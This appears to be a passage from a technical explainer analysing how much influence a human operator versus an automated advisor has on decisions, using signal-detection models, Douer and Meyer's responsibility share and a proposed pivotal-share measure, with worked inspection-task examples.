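| Operator | Agreement | Switches when first decisions differ | Cutoff difference | Responsibility share | Pivotal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses advice optimally, both d′ = 1 | 82% | 57% | 1.61 | 69% | 52% |
| Ignores advice, both d′ = 1 | 57% | 0% | 0 | 99% | 0% |
| Ignores advice, both d′ = 2.3 | 78% | 0% | 0 | 77% | 0% |

The problem gets worse as detection improves. If the operator and advisor were both infallible, the advisor's verdict would predict every action the operator took, and the operator's measured share of influence would be zero, even if the operator never saw the verdict.

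It also affects a proof by Douer and Meyer, who argue that the share approaches 1 when the operator's sensitivity far exceeds the advisor's. They reason that such an operator will rely only on their own ability, so the operator's actions will be independent of the verdicts. But an operator's actions can correlate with the verdicts even if the operator ignores the advisor. An infallible operator beside an advisor with a d′ of 2.3 would not need advice, but would have a share of only 55%.

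Douer and Meyer define the share as the operator's unique contribution, averaged over cases, and this definition is the best defence of the measure. When the operator and the advisor are both nearly infallible, even an operator who works independently adds little that the advisor doesn't already provide, so a factory could follow the advisor alone and get almost the same decisions. Knowing this helps a manager decide whether the task needs a person.

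Subtracting the responsibility share from 100% does not give the advisor's influence. For the operator who ignores an advisor with a d′ of 2.3, the remainder is 23%, yet switching off the advisor would not change any decisions. The calculation assigns everything the operator and advisor have in common to the advisor. The operator's unique contribution also need not be useful, since an operator who decided by tossing a coin would have a responsibility share of 100%.

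The uncertainty that the verdict removes, H(X) − H(X|Y), is called mutual information. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) uses a few simple causal diagrams to show that mutual information is not in general a suitable measure of causal strength. Ay and Polani had proposed an alternative, information flow, in 2008. As *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains, it uses the probabilities that would result from an intervention instead of those observed passively. The formula in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) is the one for mutual information with this substitution. The substitution removes any association due to a common cause, which in the inspection task is the true state of the item.

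One can revise the responsibility share in the same way, using the rejection rates for lights chosen at random, 73% and 21%. The remaining entropy rises from 0.684 to 0.784 bits, and the operator's share rises from 69% to 79%. An operator who ignores the advisor now has a share of exactly 100%, whatever the two sensitivities. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) studies a slightly different measure, causal information gain, which gives the same result in this task. It is the ordinary entropy of the outcome minus the entropy that remains after an intervention. The drawback of both revised measures is that a log of verdicts and actions is no longer enough to calculate them, so someone has to randomise the lights or trust a model of what would happen.

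### Measures for a single past event

These averages cover many decisions, so an inquiry into one missed defect needs different measures. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two measures for a single event, one concerning the information behind the decision and the other how reasonable the action was.

The information measure compares three estimates of the probability of a signal: one from the advisor's verdict alone, one from the operator's evidence alone, and one from both together. The closer the combined estimate is to the operator's own, the larger the operator's part:

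operator's part = D(both, advisor) / [D(both, advisor) + D(both, operator)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two probability distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common.

In their example, signals make up 20% of cases, the operator has a d′ of 1.5 and the advisor a d′ of 2. The advisor reports a signal, but the operator's reading is 1.5 standard deviations below the average for noise. The operator responds "noise", and the case turns out to be a signal. The probability of a signal is 72% given the advisor's verdict alone, 1% given the operator's evidence alone, and 8% given both. The distances are 0.58 and 0.16, so the operator's part is 0.58/(0.58 + 0.16), or 79%. It is this high despite the operator's lower sensitivity because the operator had the stronger evidence in this case. The advisor's verdict was not pivotal, since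 the operator would also have responded "noise" if the advisor had reported noise.

Douer and Meyer judge the action by comparing its expected payoff, given all the available information, with that of the best alternative. Reasonableness is the exponential of the chosen action's expected payoff divided by the exponential of the highest expected payoff. With 10 points for a correct response, −10 for a false alarm and −20 for a miss, the expected payoff was 7.6 for "noise" and −8.4 for "signal". The operator's response of "noise" therefore has a reasonableness of 1, although it was wrong.

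The reasonableness of responding "signal" would have been almost zero, but that value depends on the units of the payoffs. Dividing all the payoffs by ten would raise it to 0.20 without changing the decision. Only the value of 1 for the best action does not depend on the units. The information measure is harder to apply in practice because it requires the exact evidence the operator had at the time. A laboratory can record the length of a rectangle, but an inquiry usually has only the operator's recollection. The measure also assumes that the operator combined the two sources optimally, so Douer and Meyer treat it as a benchmark rather than a description of what the person was thinking.

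### Structural causal models

A structural causal model represents a system as a set of equations, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes and some random input. To predict the effect of an intervention, we replace an equation and leave the others unchanged. To find out what would have happened in a particular past case, we also keep that case's random inputs. The pivotal share is this second kind of calculation, since it changes the verdict but keeps the operator's evidence.

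Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use such models to compare whole arrangements. They consider a system in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. An arrangement is blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely than a reference arrangement would, with a discount if it saves money or effort. For individual errors, they ask whether a human working alone would have made the same one. If not, the error was avoidable, and responsibility lies with the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism. If so, it was inevitable, and the human is responsible only if the AI had flagged the case. (Whether such causal assignments should also settle moral or legal responsibility is a separate matter.)

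Qi, Schölkopf and Jin tested this on chest X-rays, using a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one in place of the doctor. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and the AI had flagged only two of the inevitable errors. By their rules, the simulated doctor was responsible for two of the 158 errors. That result depends heavily on the 83 inevitable errors that the AI did not flag. The researchers acknowledge that flagging them would have changed nothing, but hold the AI and the designer responsible because a trustworthy system should have asked for help. For these errors, the framework assigns responsibility based on how the AI should have behaved and does not measure causal influence.

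The comparison with a human working alone can also be useful when the operator decides every case. In the example with two detectors of d′ = 1, the advisor's verdict prevents 147 errors per 1,000 items and causes 96 by persuading the operator to abandon a correct first decision, for a net gain of about 50 correct decisions. Introducing the advisor has zero blameworthiness because it makes errors less likely overall, but none of the 96 errors would have occurred without it.

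## Why can the same sensitivity ratio give different divisions of influence?

The sensitivity ratio R is the advisor's d′ divided by the operator's. In the paper that introduced the responsibility share, Douer and Meyer suggest that a designer may not need the exact value of either sensitivity, because an estimate of R can often confine the share to a limited interval. This interval is narrow for some ratios and very wide for others, including a ratio of 1.

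### Two propositions about the responsibility share

Douer and Meyer support their suggestion with two propositions. According to Proposition 1, the operator's responsibility share rises steadily with the operator's d′ and falls steadily with the advisor's. According to Proposition 2, when the operator and the advisor have matched criteria (the same payoffs and the same assumed prevalence), the operator's share tends to 0 as R grows without limit and to 1 as R shrinks towards 0. An operator with poor sensitivity could therefore still have a large share if the advisor's sensitivity was much worse.

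To prove that the operator's share rises with the operator's sensitivity, Douer and Meyer hold the advisor fixed. The probability of a signal after each verdict then stays the same, and so do the operator's two response criteria. Each cutoff is the logarithm of its criterion, divided by the operator's d′, so both cutoffs move towards zero as d′ increases. They conclude that the operator's action depends less on the advisor's verdict and that the operator's share must rise.

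In the other half of Proposition 1, the operator stays fixed and the advisor improves. The advisor's hit rate approaches 1 and its false-alarm rate approaches 0, so a "signal" verdict makes a signal almost certain and a "noise" verdict almost rules it out. The operator's cutoffs move apart until the operator nearly always follows the verdict. H(X|Y), the uncertainty about the action once the verdict is known, falls to zero. H(X), the total uncertainty about the action, approaches the entropy of the true state, which is above zero as long as signals and noise both occur. The responsibility share is H(X|Y)/H(X), so it tends to 0.

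The argument about the operator omits the effect of both parties tracking the same true state. A more sensitive operator tracks that state more closely, which makes the advisor's verdict a better predictor of the operator's action. The converging cutoffs make it a worse predictor, and in the inspection task their effect is larger. With an advisor whose d′ is 2.3, the operator's share rises from 12% at a d′ of 1 to 47% at 2.3 and 54% at 4. Proposition 1 therefore correctly predicts the direction of change in this task, although its proof does not establish it.

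Douer and Meyer prove Proposition 2 by way of the joint sensitivity. An ideal pair can do no worse than the advisor alone, since the operator could always follow the verdict, and no better than √(d′_op² + d′_adv²), the value for graded advice. Since d′_op equals d′_adv/R, the upper limit is

d′_adv × √(1 + 1/R²)

which approaches d′_adv as R grows. A pair that performs no better than its advisor, they reason, must be one in which the operator acts on the verdict alone, and the share is then 0.

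We can check this limit in the inspection task. The weight of a verdict is almost proportional to the advisor's d′, so for any advisor with a d′ up to 3, the operator's cutoffs are between 0.80R and 0.88R from the midpoint. As R grows, the cutoffs move beyond almost all the evidence that a weak operator receives.

This result requires the operator and advisor to use the same criterion, β. The advisor reports a signal only when its likelihood ratio exceeds β, so the average ratio over all its "signal" verdicts, H_adv/F_adv, must also exceed β. An operator with the same β and no useful evidence of their own should therefore follow the verdict every time. If the operator's criterion were higher than the advisor's, a "signal" verdict alone might not be enough for the operator to report a signal.

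The proof for small R has the same form with the roles reversed. Because the joint sensitivity approaches the operator's own d′, Douer and Meyer infer that the operator's actions become independent of the verdict, but this inference is wrong in an important case.

### The range at equal sensitivity

Douer and Meyer calculated the operator's share between the two limits for a weapon system whose operator must decide which objects to engage. Targets made up 20% of the objects, both criteria were about 2.7, and each d′ ranged from 0.6 to 3. The operator's share dropped below 20% once R exceeded 2 and was close to 0 once R exceeded 3. When R was below 1/3, the operator was almost fully responsible.

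At R = 1, they found that the operator's share was between 60% and 80% when both sensitivities were low and between 40% and 60% when both were high. Their formulas give a wider spread at the extremes of the range, from 74% when both have a d′ of 0.6 to 34% when both have a d′ of 3. A designer who knew only that the operator and the advisor were equally sensitive could not tell whether the operator contributed a third or three-quarters of the uncertainty about the action.

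Douer and Meyer report that other prevalences and payoffs lead to the same conclusions, as long as the criteria match. The boundaries shift a little, however. In the inspection task, where 40% of items are defective, the influence of an operator with a d′ of 0.6 falls below 20% only when R exceeds about 2.2.

For their experiment with the inspection task, Douer and Meyer chose four pairings with theoretical shares from 12% to 87%. The table lists those shares, along with the advisor's pivotal share and how often the final action matches the verdict, both calculated from the same model.

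| Operator's d′ | Advisor's d′ | R | Operator's responsibility share | Advisor's pivotal share | Action matches verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% | 52% | 82% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 12% | 92% | 98% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.43 | 87% | 15% | 71% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1 | 47% | 36% | 90% |

When the sensitivities differ, both measures show that the more sensitive party has more influence. When the advisor is more sensitive, it decides 92% of cases and the operator's responsibility share is 12%. When the sensitivities are reversed, the advisor decides 15% of cases and the operator's share is 87%.

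The two pairings with R = 1 are harder to interpret. Replacing a weak operator and a weak advisor with strong ones lowers the operator's responsibility share from 69% to 47%, which suggests that the advisor has become more influential. But the advisor's pivotal share also falls, from 52% to 36%, so its verdict decides fewer cases.

### Why the two measures disagree

The pivotal share falls because the operator's average evidence moves further from zero while the cutoffs barely change. Both operators give their advisor about the same weight relative to their own evidence, so the cutoffs are similar, at ±0.81 for the weak pair and ±0.85 for the strong pair. For the weak operator, the evidence averages −0.5 for intact items and +0.5 for defective ones. Both averages lie between the cutoffs, where the operator's decision follows the light. For the strong operator, the averages are −1.15 and +1.15,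 both outside the cutoffs, so a typical item gives the operator enough evidence to overrule the light.

The responsibility share is lower for the strong pair because the strong operator, though less often in need of the light, more often reaches the same answer without it. In the weak pair, the operator's own evidence settles the decision on 48% of all items, and the action matches the light on 61% of those. In the strong pair, it settles the decision on 64% of all items, and the action matches the light on 85% of those. The operator's actions are therefore easier to predict from the lights in the strong pair, and the responsibility share measures how much uncertainty about the actions remains once the lights are known.

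The revised responsibility share, which uses randomised lights, confirms that this is the reason. The operator's share is now 79% in the weak pair and 90% in the strong one, so it rises when both members improve, consistent with the fall in the pivotal share.

The same thing happens with Douer and Meyer's values for the weapon system. As both sensitivities rise from 0.6 to 3, the operator's responsibility share falls from 74% to 34%, and the advisor's pivotal share falls from 56% to 24%. If both sensitivities kept rising without limit, the pivotal share would approach zero along with the responsibility share, because the operator would always know the answer without the advisor's verdict.

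Which measure to use depends on the decision. The responsibility share is the better guide for a manager deciding whether to remove the inspector. The pivotal share is the relevant one for a manager worried that a faulty or manipulated advisor might change the outcome, and by that measure the strong pair is safer.

### Whether weak advice has less influence

Douer and Meyer explain the weak pair's higher responsibility share differently. They argue that when both sensitivities are low, the advisor can add little to the decision, so the operator relies more on their own ability even though it is limited. When both are high, the operator gives similar weight to two accurate sources.

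The cutoffs do not support this. An operator who relied less on weak advice would keep the cutoffs closer together, but they are ±0.81 with the weaker advisor, nearly as wide as the ±0.85 with the stronger one. A red light from the weaker advisor adds less to the log odds of a defect (0.81 against 1.95), but the weak operator's own evidence also counts for less, in nearly the same proportion. Two equally sensitive sources should therefore get similar weight whether both are good or both are bad.

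The point is clearest at the bottom of the scale. Suppose both sensitivities were so close to zero that neither the operator nor the advisor did noticeably better than a coin. The ideal cutoffs would still be ±0.80, and the advisor's verdict would decide 58% of all cases, more than at any higher level of shared sensitivity. The operator would have almost nothing to set against it. (The operator's responsibility share in that situation would be 75%, which is also its highest possible value for an equal pair in this task.)

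Weak advice does add little accuracy, with a net gain of only about 50 correct decisions per 1,000 items. In the strong pair, the advisor prevents 89 errors and causes 32, for a net gain of 57, while changing only 121 decisions, compared with 243 in the weak pair. A weak advisor therefore has a great deal of influence over an equally weak operator but improves the operator's decisions only slightly. Douer and Meyer's explanation does not hold because advice can influence decisions more than it improves them.

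### An operator who never makes a mistake

Whether the responsibility share tends to 1 as R approaches 0 depends on how R shrinks. If the advisor's d′ falls to zero, its verdicts become unrelated to the true state, the operator gives them no weight, and the share approaches 1. If the operator's d′ grows while the advisor's stays the same, the operator's actions approach the truth, which the verdict still predicts as well as before, so the share does not approach 1.

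An infallible operator, for whom R = 0, rejects all the defective items and no others, so an observer learns exactly as much about the operator's action from the advisor's verdict as about the item. Before the verdict, the observer's uncertainty about the action is 0.97 bits. An advisor with a d′ of 1 reduces it to 0.87 bits, so the operator's responsibility share is 89%. An advisor with a d′ of 2.3 reduces it to 0.53 bits, which gives the 55% share mentioned earlier.

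These figures are upper limits. When an operator working with the more sensitive advisor improves from a d′ of 2.3 to 3 and then to 4, the responsibility share rises from 47% to 52% and then to 54%, but further improvement cannot raise it above 55%. A better advisor lowers this limit. If the advisor's d′ is 4.6 and the operator is ten times as sensitive, R is only 0.1 and the operator is practically infallible. The responsibility share is then 9%, even though the advisor's verdict almost never changes a decision.

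The error in the proof is inferring that an operator who performs as if working alone must decide independently of the advisor's verdicts. The operator's decisions can still correlate with the verdicts, because both depend on the true state. The limit is 1 only if the advisor's sensitivity also approaches zero.

Douer and Meyer's numerical results could hardly have shown this. Neither d′ went above 3, so R could fall below 1/3 only if the advisor's d′ was below 1. In the weapon task, even an infallible operator paired with such an advisor would have had at least a 92% share of the influence, so the curve appeared to approach 100%.

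The problem also affects how one reads the share in practice. In their later paper on past events, Douer and Meyer explain that the share is 1 when the system's variables do not affect the distribution of outcomes, so the system makes no real contribution. An infallible operator's outcomes are unaffected by the advisor in this sense, but the share can be 55% or 9%. Douer and Meyer do recognise a related difficulty with their measure for a single event, since the operator's part can be small even when the operator's evidence alone would have led to nearly the same probability of a signal. They recommend reporting the two distances behind the ratio as well as the ratio. Reporting the pivotal share beside the average responsibility share would help in a similar way.

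The pivotal share has the same two limits as its counterpart in Proposition 2. In the inspection task, it tends to 0 as R approaches 0, whether the advisor gets worse or the operator gets better, and to 1 as R grows without limit.

### When the ratio is enough

The absolute sensitivities matter little when R is high enough. In the inspection task, if the advisor is three times as sensitive as the operator (R = 3), its verdict decides 98% of cases, whether the operator and advisor have d′ values of 0.6 and 1.8 or 1 and 3. The operator's responsibility share is below 5% for both pairs. At R = 2 the difference between pairs is still small. The advisor's verdict decides 88% of cases for d′ values of 0.6 and 1.2, and 84% for 1.5 and 3. At R = 1 it decides 56% of cases if both have a d′ of 0.6, and 26% if both have a d′ of 3.

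At R = 1, the operator gives way in a similar share of disagreements whether the operator and advisor are both weak or both strong. If the operator first judges each item alone, the weak operator, with a d′ of 1, gives way to the equally weak advisor in 57% of their disagreements, and the strong operator gives way to the strong advisor in 55%. However, the weak pair disagrees on 43% of items and the strong pair on 22%. The ratio therefore predicts who prevails in a disagreement much better than it predicts how many decisions the advisor will change.

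Comparisons of accuracy can also depend on the ratio alone. If two people weight their evidence equally, their joint sensitivity is the sum of their d′ values divided by √2. This exceeds the better member's d′ only if the weaker member's d′ is more than √2 − 1 (about 0.41) times the better member's, whatever the absolute values. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* describes an experiment in which pairs of people shared their confidence through touch. As a model of confidence sharing had predicted, pairs with a ratio above 0.4 did better than their better member and pairs with a lower ratio did worse, although only five pairs had a lower ratio. The experiment measured the pairs' performance, and two pairs with the same relative gain can still differ in how often one member changes the other's mind.

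The ratio determines the weighting exactly when the advisor reports a graded score and the two sets of evidence are independent. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who combines such advice with their own evidence. If the sources do not overlap and the worker uses them correctly, the advisor's share is the R²/(1 + R²) derived earlier, which is one half when the sensitivities are equal.

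Kong and colleagues also derive the switching rate, the probability that the advice changes the worker's initial decision. It depends on the sensitivities themselves as well as their ratio. Their formula gives a rate of about 21% when both sources have a d′ of 1 and about 11% when both have a d′ of 2.3, although the worker weights them equally in both cases.

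## What else changes the advisor's influence when both sensitivities stay the same?

In the pairings compared so far, the operator and the advisor use matched criteria and make independent errors, the operator may always overrule the advisor's verdict, and neither one's ability changes. Relaxing one of these conditions can change the advisor's influence as much as replacing the advisor would.

### An advisor set to catch every defect

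When the operator with a d′ of 1 and the advisor with a d′ of 2.3 both use a criterion of 1, the operator's responsibility share is 12% and the advisor's verdict is pivotal in 92% of cases. The lenient advisor has the same d′ but a criterion of 0.03, so it shows a red light for most items. Douer and Meyer calculate that if the factory switches to this advisor, the ideal operator's responsibility share rises to 73%. The pivotal share, calculated from the same model, falls to 61%.

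| | Advisor's β = 1 | Advisor's β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a red light | 43% | 79% |
| Probability of a defect after red | 82% | 51% |
| Probability of a defect after green | 9% | 1% |
| Operator's cutoff after red | −1.95 | −0.43 |
| Operator's cutoff after green | +1.95 | +4.55 |
| Operator's responsibility share | 12% | 73% |
| Advisor's pivotal share | 92% | 61% |
| Correct decisions by the pair | 88% | 75% |

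Before seeing any light, the operator knows that 40% of items are defective. A red light from the lenient advisor raises the probability of a defect only to 51%, so the operator still has to judge the item's length, and rejects about two-thirds of the red items. A green light practically rules out a defect, so the operator should accept the item almost regardless of its length. Nearly four in five lights are red, so most decisions depend on the operator's own judgment.

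The pivotal share stays fairly high because it also includes the effect of lights that the advisor did not show. On 51% of all items, the light is red and the operator rejects the item but would have accepted it if the light had been green. Much of the lenient advisor's pivotal share therefore comes from the rare green light. The responsibility share gives the green light less weight because it averages over the lights as they actually occur.

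The operator's larger share does not make the pair better. With the lenient advisor, the pair earns 0.42 points per item instead of 0.71. Judged by responsibility share alone, this advisor resembles the matched advisor with a d′ of 1, which leaves the same operator a share of 69%. (Douer and Meyer went on to test the prediction with human participants.)

### An operator who needs stronger evidence

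The criteria also stop matching if the operator's payoffs change. Suppose scrapping a good part becomes so expensive that the operator's best criterion without advice rises from 1 to 10, while the advisor's stays at 1. The advisor's lights are as informative as before, and a red light from the more sensitive advisor still adds 1.95 to the log odds of a defect. But the operator now needs more evidence to reject a part, so both cutoffs move up by the same distance, from −1.95 and +1.95 to 0.36 and 4.25. Most items produce evidence below the new range, and the operator accepts them whichever light comes on.

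The next table repeats the calculation for three pairs, with 40% of items defective throughout.

| Operator's d′ | Advisor's d′ | R | Responsibility share, operator's β = 1 | Responsibility share, operator's β = 10 | Pivotal share, operator's β = 1 | Pivotal share, operator's β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.43 | 87% | 87% | 15% | 13% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42% | 74% | 72% | 15% |
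| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 12% | 57% | 92% | 34% |

In their weapon example, Douer and Meyer found the same pattern at three ratios of advisor to operator sensitivity (R). At R = 1/3, the operator's share of responsibility was very high regardless of the criteria. At R = 3, it was below 10% when the two criteria were similar, but rose to 40–50% when the operator's criterion was more than ten times larger or smaller than the advisor's. The difference in criteria had a more prominent effect at R = 1.5, where the advisor was only somewhat better than the operator and neither was very sensitive.

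Douer and Meyer explain that the advisor's recommendations may conflict with the operator's incentives, so a rational operator relies on them less. This describes the operator's decisions correctly but could mislead someone about the reasoning behind them. When only the operator's payoffs change, the ideal operator still gives each verdict its full weight as evidence but requires more evidence in total. An observer who saw this person repeatedly ignore red lights might wrongly conclude that the operator distrusted the advisor.

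### When defects become rarer

A fall in prevalence raises the optimal criterion for both operator and advisor. Their criteria still match if both adjust, but diverge if only one does, much as they do when payoffs differ. The table shows how rarer defects affect the same pair (operator d′ = 1, advisor d′ = 2.3) when the payoffs stay the same.

| Defective items | Who adjusts | Advisor's β | Operator's β | Responsibility share | Pivotal share |
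|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | – | 1 | 1 | 12% | 92% |
| 20% | Both | 2.7 | 2.7 | 11% | 88% |
| 20% | Operator only | 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 73% |
| 2% | Both | 33 | 33 | 9% | 71% |
| 2% | Operator only | 1 | 33 | 68% | 2% |
| 2% | Advisor only | 33 | 1 | 96% | 82% |

If both the operator and the advisor adjust, the responsibility share barely changes even when only one item in fifty is defective. The pivotal share falls because, at that prevalence, 29% of intact items look good enough for the operator to overrule a red light. But this drop is small compared with the effect of only one of them failing to adjust.

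A factory may improve its production line without adjusting the threshold of its inspection software. The advisor is then as sensitive as before, but at a defect prevalence of 2%, only one red light in eight is correct. An operator who knows this should accept nearly every item, including most with red lights, so the advisor's verdict decides only 2% of cases. The pair catches 13% of the defects, compared with 34% when the advisor has the right threshold.

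The last row shows the opposite failure, in which the engineer adjusts the advisor but the operator still believes that 40% of items are defective. This operator rejects 17% of the intact items, even though nearly all of them have green lights. The responsibility share is high, at 96%, because the operator makes many mistakes on their own. The pivotal share is also high, because the operator would reject almost any item with a red light. The operator therefore contributes nearly all the uncertainty about the action, but a fault that turned the lights red would still change most decisions.

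### Shared errors

The advisor's influence also depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the operator. For example, glare on a metal part may hide a defect from both the inspector and a camera. Let ρ be the correlation between the operator's evidence and the advisor's score among items that are all defective or all intact. If the two are independent, ρ = 0.

*Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group* (Sorkin and Dai, 1994) defines the ideal group as the one with the best detection performance its members' individual abilities allow. That performance depends on the number of detectors, their sensitivities and the correlation among their observations (Sorkin and Dai, 1993, *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*). *Signal-detection analysis of group decision making* (Sorkin and colleagues, 2001) also includes the correlation among members' judgments in its model of human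 groups performing a visual detection task.

For one operator and one advisor that reports its full score, the Gaussian model gives a short answer. The evidence from both together changes the log odds of a signal by

[(d′_op − ρ × d′_adv) × x_op + (d′_adv − ρ × d′_op) × x_adv] / (1 − ρ²)

and the joint sensitivity is

joint d′² = (d′_op² + d′_adv² − 2ρ × d′_op × d′_adv) / (1 − ρ²)

When ρ = 0, these become the weighted sum and the sum of squares for independent sources. If the correlation is positive, the operator's weight falls by ρ times the advisor's sensitivity, because the advisor's score already includes part of what the operator sees.

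If an operator with a d′ of 1 and an advisor with a d′ of 2 have independent evidence, their squared joint sensitivity is 5. The operator contributes 1 of that 5, or 20%. At a correlation of ρ = 0.25, the operator's weight relative to the advisor's drops from 0.5 to 0.29, and the joint sensitivity drops from 2.24 to 2.07. At ρ = 0.5, the operator's weight is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the joint sensitivity is exactly 2, the same as the advisor's alone, although the operator can still tell signals from noise as well as before.

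The operator's weight reaches zero when ρ equals d′_op/d′_adv, or 1/R. The better the advisor is relative to the operator, the less correlation it takes to make the operator's evidence redundant. For the operator with a d′ of 1 and the advisor with 2.3, a correlation of 0.43 is enough. Two equally sensitive members should get equal weight if ρ is below 1, but they gain less from working together as ρ rises. With a d′ of 1 each, their joint sensitivity falls from 1.41 to 1.15 as ρ goes from 0 to 0.5.

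When ρ exceeds 1/R, the operator's weight becomes negative and the joint sensitivity starts to rise again. In the glare example, the operator's reading would then mainly indicate glare, so a high reading would be a reason to discount the advisor's score. A computer given the exact value of ρ could make use of this. An inspector is unlikely to manage it by eye, and could make the result worse by using the wrong value of ρ.

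In the redundant case, where ρ = 1/R, the operator's evidence would add nothing for someone who knew the advisor's score. An operator who sees only a red or green light does not know that score. But with matched criteria, every score that produces a red light favours rejection and every score that produces a green light favours acceptance, so the ideal operator should follow every verdict. In the (1, 2.3) pair, the operator's responsibility share falls from 12% to 0 and the advisor's pivotal share rises from 92% to 100%, with both sensitivities unchanged.

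An operator who doesn't know about the correlation will keep using the weights for independent evidence. If the operator's sensitivity is 1, the advisor's is 2, and the correlation is 0.5, those weights give a joint sensitivity of 5/√7, or 1.89. This is less than the advisor achieves alone, because the operator counts the shared evidence twice. Kong and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect.

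A factory can check whether its operators and the advisor make the same errors by having operators judge a batch of items without the advisor's light and later finding out which items were defective. Suppose the operator and the advisor each have a d′ of 1, use a cutoff of zero and miss 31% of the defective items. If their errors are independent, both should miss the same defective item about 10% of the time. At ρ = 0.5, both miss 16% of the defective items. The factory needs to compare the observed rate of shared errors with the rate expected under independence separately for defective and intact items.

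### The power to overrule only one verdict

Formal authority can also limit what an operator contributes. Douer and Meyer compare two forms of human control in the weapon example. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a human "on the loop" can stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead. Under both forms, the human can also order an attack on an object that the advisor has classified as noise. The ideal operator therefore makes the same decisions and has the same responsibility share in either case, as long as there is enough time to respond.

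*Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) reports an experiment with 400 participants, who tended to contribute less to the outcome when the automation made decisions under their supervision than when it only advised them. Saad and Meyer adapted an existing model of human contribution to account for this difference, and the adapted model's predictions generally matched the participants' behaviour.

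A stricter arrangement removes some of the operator's options. For example, the inspector might be allowed to accept an item despite a red light, but not to reject one with a green light. Such a veto is common in proposals for human oversight because it lets a person stop a machine from taking a harmful action. When inspector and advisor both have a d′ of 1, the veto has the following effects.

| Operator may overrule | Operator's responsibility share | Advisor's pivotal share | Defects missed | Intact items rejected |
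|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts | 69% | 52% | 26% | 26% |
| Red only | 36% | 73% | 37% | 19% |
| Green only | 34% | 79% | – | – |

The first restriction almost halves the operator's responsibility share. The 54% of items with green lights are now always accepted, so the outcome is uncertain only for items with red lights. For those, the operator uses the same cutoff as before, −0.81, and still rejects 79%. The advisor's pivotal share rises because a green light now guarantees acceptance, even for an item so long that the operator would certainly have rejected it.

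This restriction lowers the average score from 0.38 to 0.32 points per item, even though the pair still makes about 74% of decisions correctly. The score falls because the operator can no longer catch defective items that get a green light, and in this factory a missed defect is penalized twice as heavily as a wrongly rejected part.

How much the restriction matters depends on the advisor's criterion. With the lenient advisor, whose criterion is 0.03, an operator with a d′ of 1 should almost never overrule a green light, so removing the power to do so leaves the operator's responsibility share at 73% and pivotal share at 61%. An operator who can only veto red lights can thus have a larger responsibility share than the 12% held by an operator with full authority and a well-matched advisor. The operator's contribution to the outcome therefore cannot be inferred from their formal powers alone.

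### Sensitivity that changes during an event

The responsibility share assumes stable conditions. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) instead model decisions in which the relevant quantities change over time. Their model uses causation strength, which is how strongly one factor affects another. They apply it to a yes-or-no classification task to examine when the automation is likely to move a person away from their original position.

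They find that the automation needs high sensitivity to have much influence, but that high sensitivity is not enough. Whatever its ability, it is unlikely to change the mind of a highly sensitive operator. The standard model helps to explain why. An operator with a d′ of 3 and a cutoff of zero is wrong about only 7% of items when working alone, so even an infallible advisor would change only 7% of that operator's first decisions. For an operator with a d′ of 1, it would change 31%. (Saad and Meyer's result concerns changes of mind. The pivotal share of an infallible advisor would be 100% in both cases, because the ideal operator would follow its verdict whatever it was.)

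Since the operator's ability matters so much, fatigue can shift influence to the automation even if the automation doesn't change. Saad and Meyer call this sensitivity to changes in the operator's ability a "Responsibility Cliff". The static calculations below give a sense of how steeply the operator's responsibility share and the advisor's pivotal share change with the operator's ability when the advisor has a d′ of 2.3 and a matched criterion.

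| Operator's d′ | Operator's responsibility share | Advisor's pivotal share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 47% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 1 | 12% | 92% |

If an inspector's d′ were 2.3 in the first half of a shift and 1 in the second, the inspector's responsibility share, calculated from a log of the whole shift, would be about 32%. That is lower than the share in the first half and higher than the share in the second, so an inquiry into a defect missed late in the day would overestimate the inspector's share if it used the average.

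These figures also assume that tired operators know how much their sensitivity has fallen and adjust their cutoffs to match. Suppose instead that fatigue makes an inspector's readings of length noisier, but the inspector doesn't notice and keeps rejecting at the same lengths as before. The advisor's verdict then decides 25% of cases, fewer than when the inspector was fresh, although it should decide 92%. The pair's accuracy falls to 78%, ten percentage points below what the advisor would achieve alone.

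## Do operators give the advisor as much influence as the theory predicts?

A tired inspector who doesn't notice their own decline gives the advisor too little influence. In two experiments with the inspection task, Douer and Meyer found the same error in people who were not tired. Participants moved their cutoffs in the right direction after each light, but when the advisor was much more sensitive than they were, they moved them only about half as far as they should have.

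### Weak operators with a strong advisor

The first experiment had 60 students from Tel Aviv University, most of them in engineering. Half judged rectangles whose lengths allowed a d′ of 1, and the other half judged rectangles that allowed a d′ of 2.3. Each participant judged 100 items with each of the two advisors, so there were 30 participants for each pairing of operator and advisor sensitivity. The instructions described a factory considering two advisory systems and asked participants to rate and compare them. Participants knew that the systems might differ in accuracy, but had to learn each one's accuracy from experience. After every item, the screen showed whether their answer was correct. The rectangle appeared in a different place each time so that participants could not mark a cutoff on the screen.

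| Operator's d′ | Advisor's d′ | Responsibility share, predicted | Responsibility share, measured | Cutoff difference, best | Cutoff difference, measured | Pivotal share, predicted | Pivotal share, from measured cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 52% | 40% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 3.9 | 2.0 | 92% | 62% |
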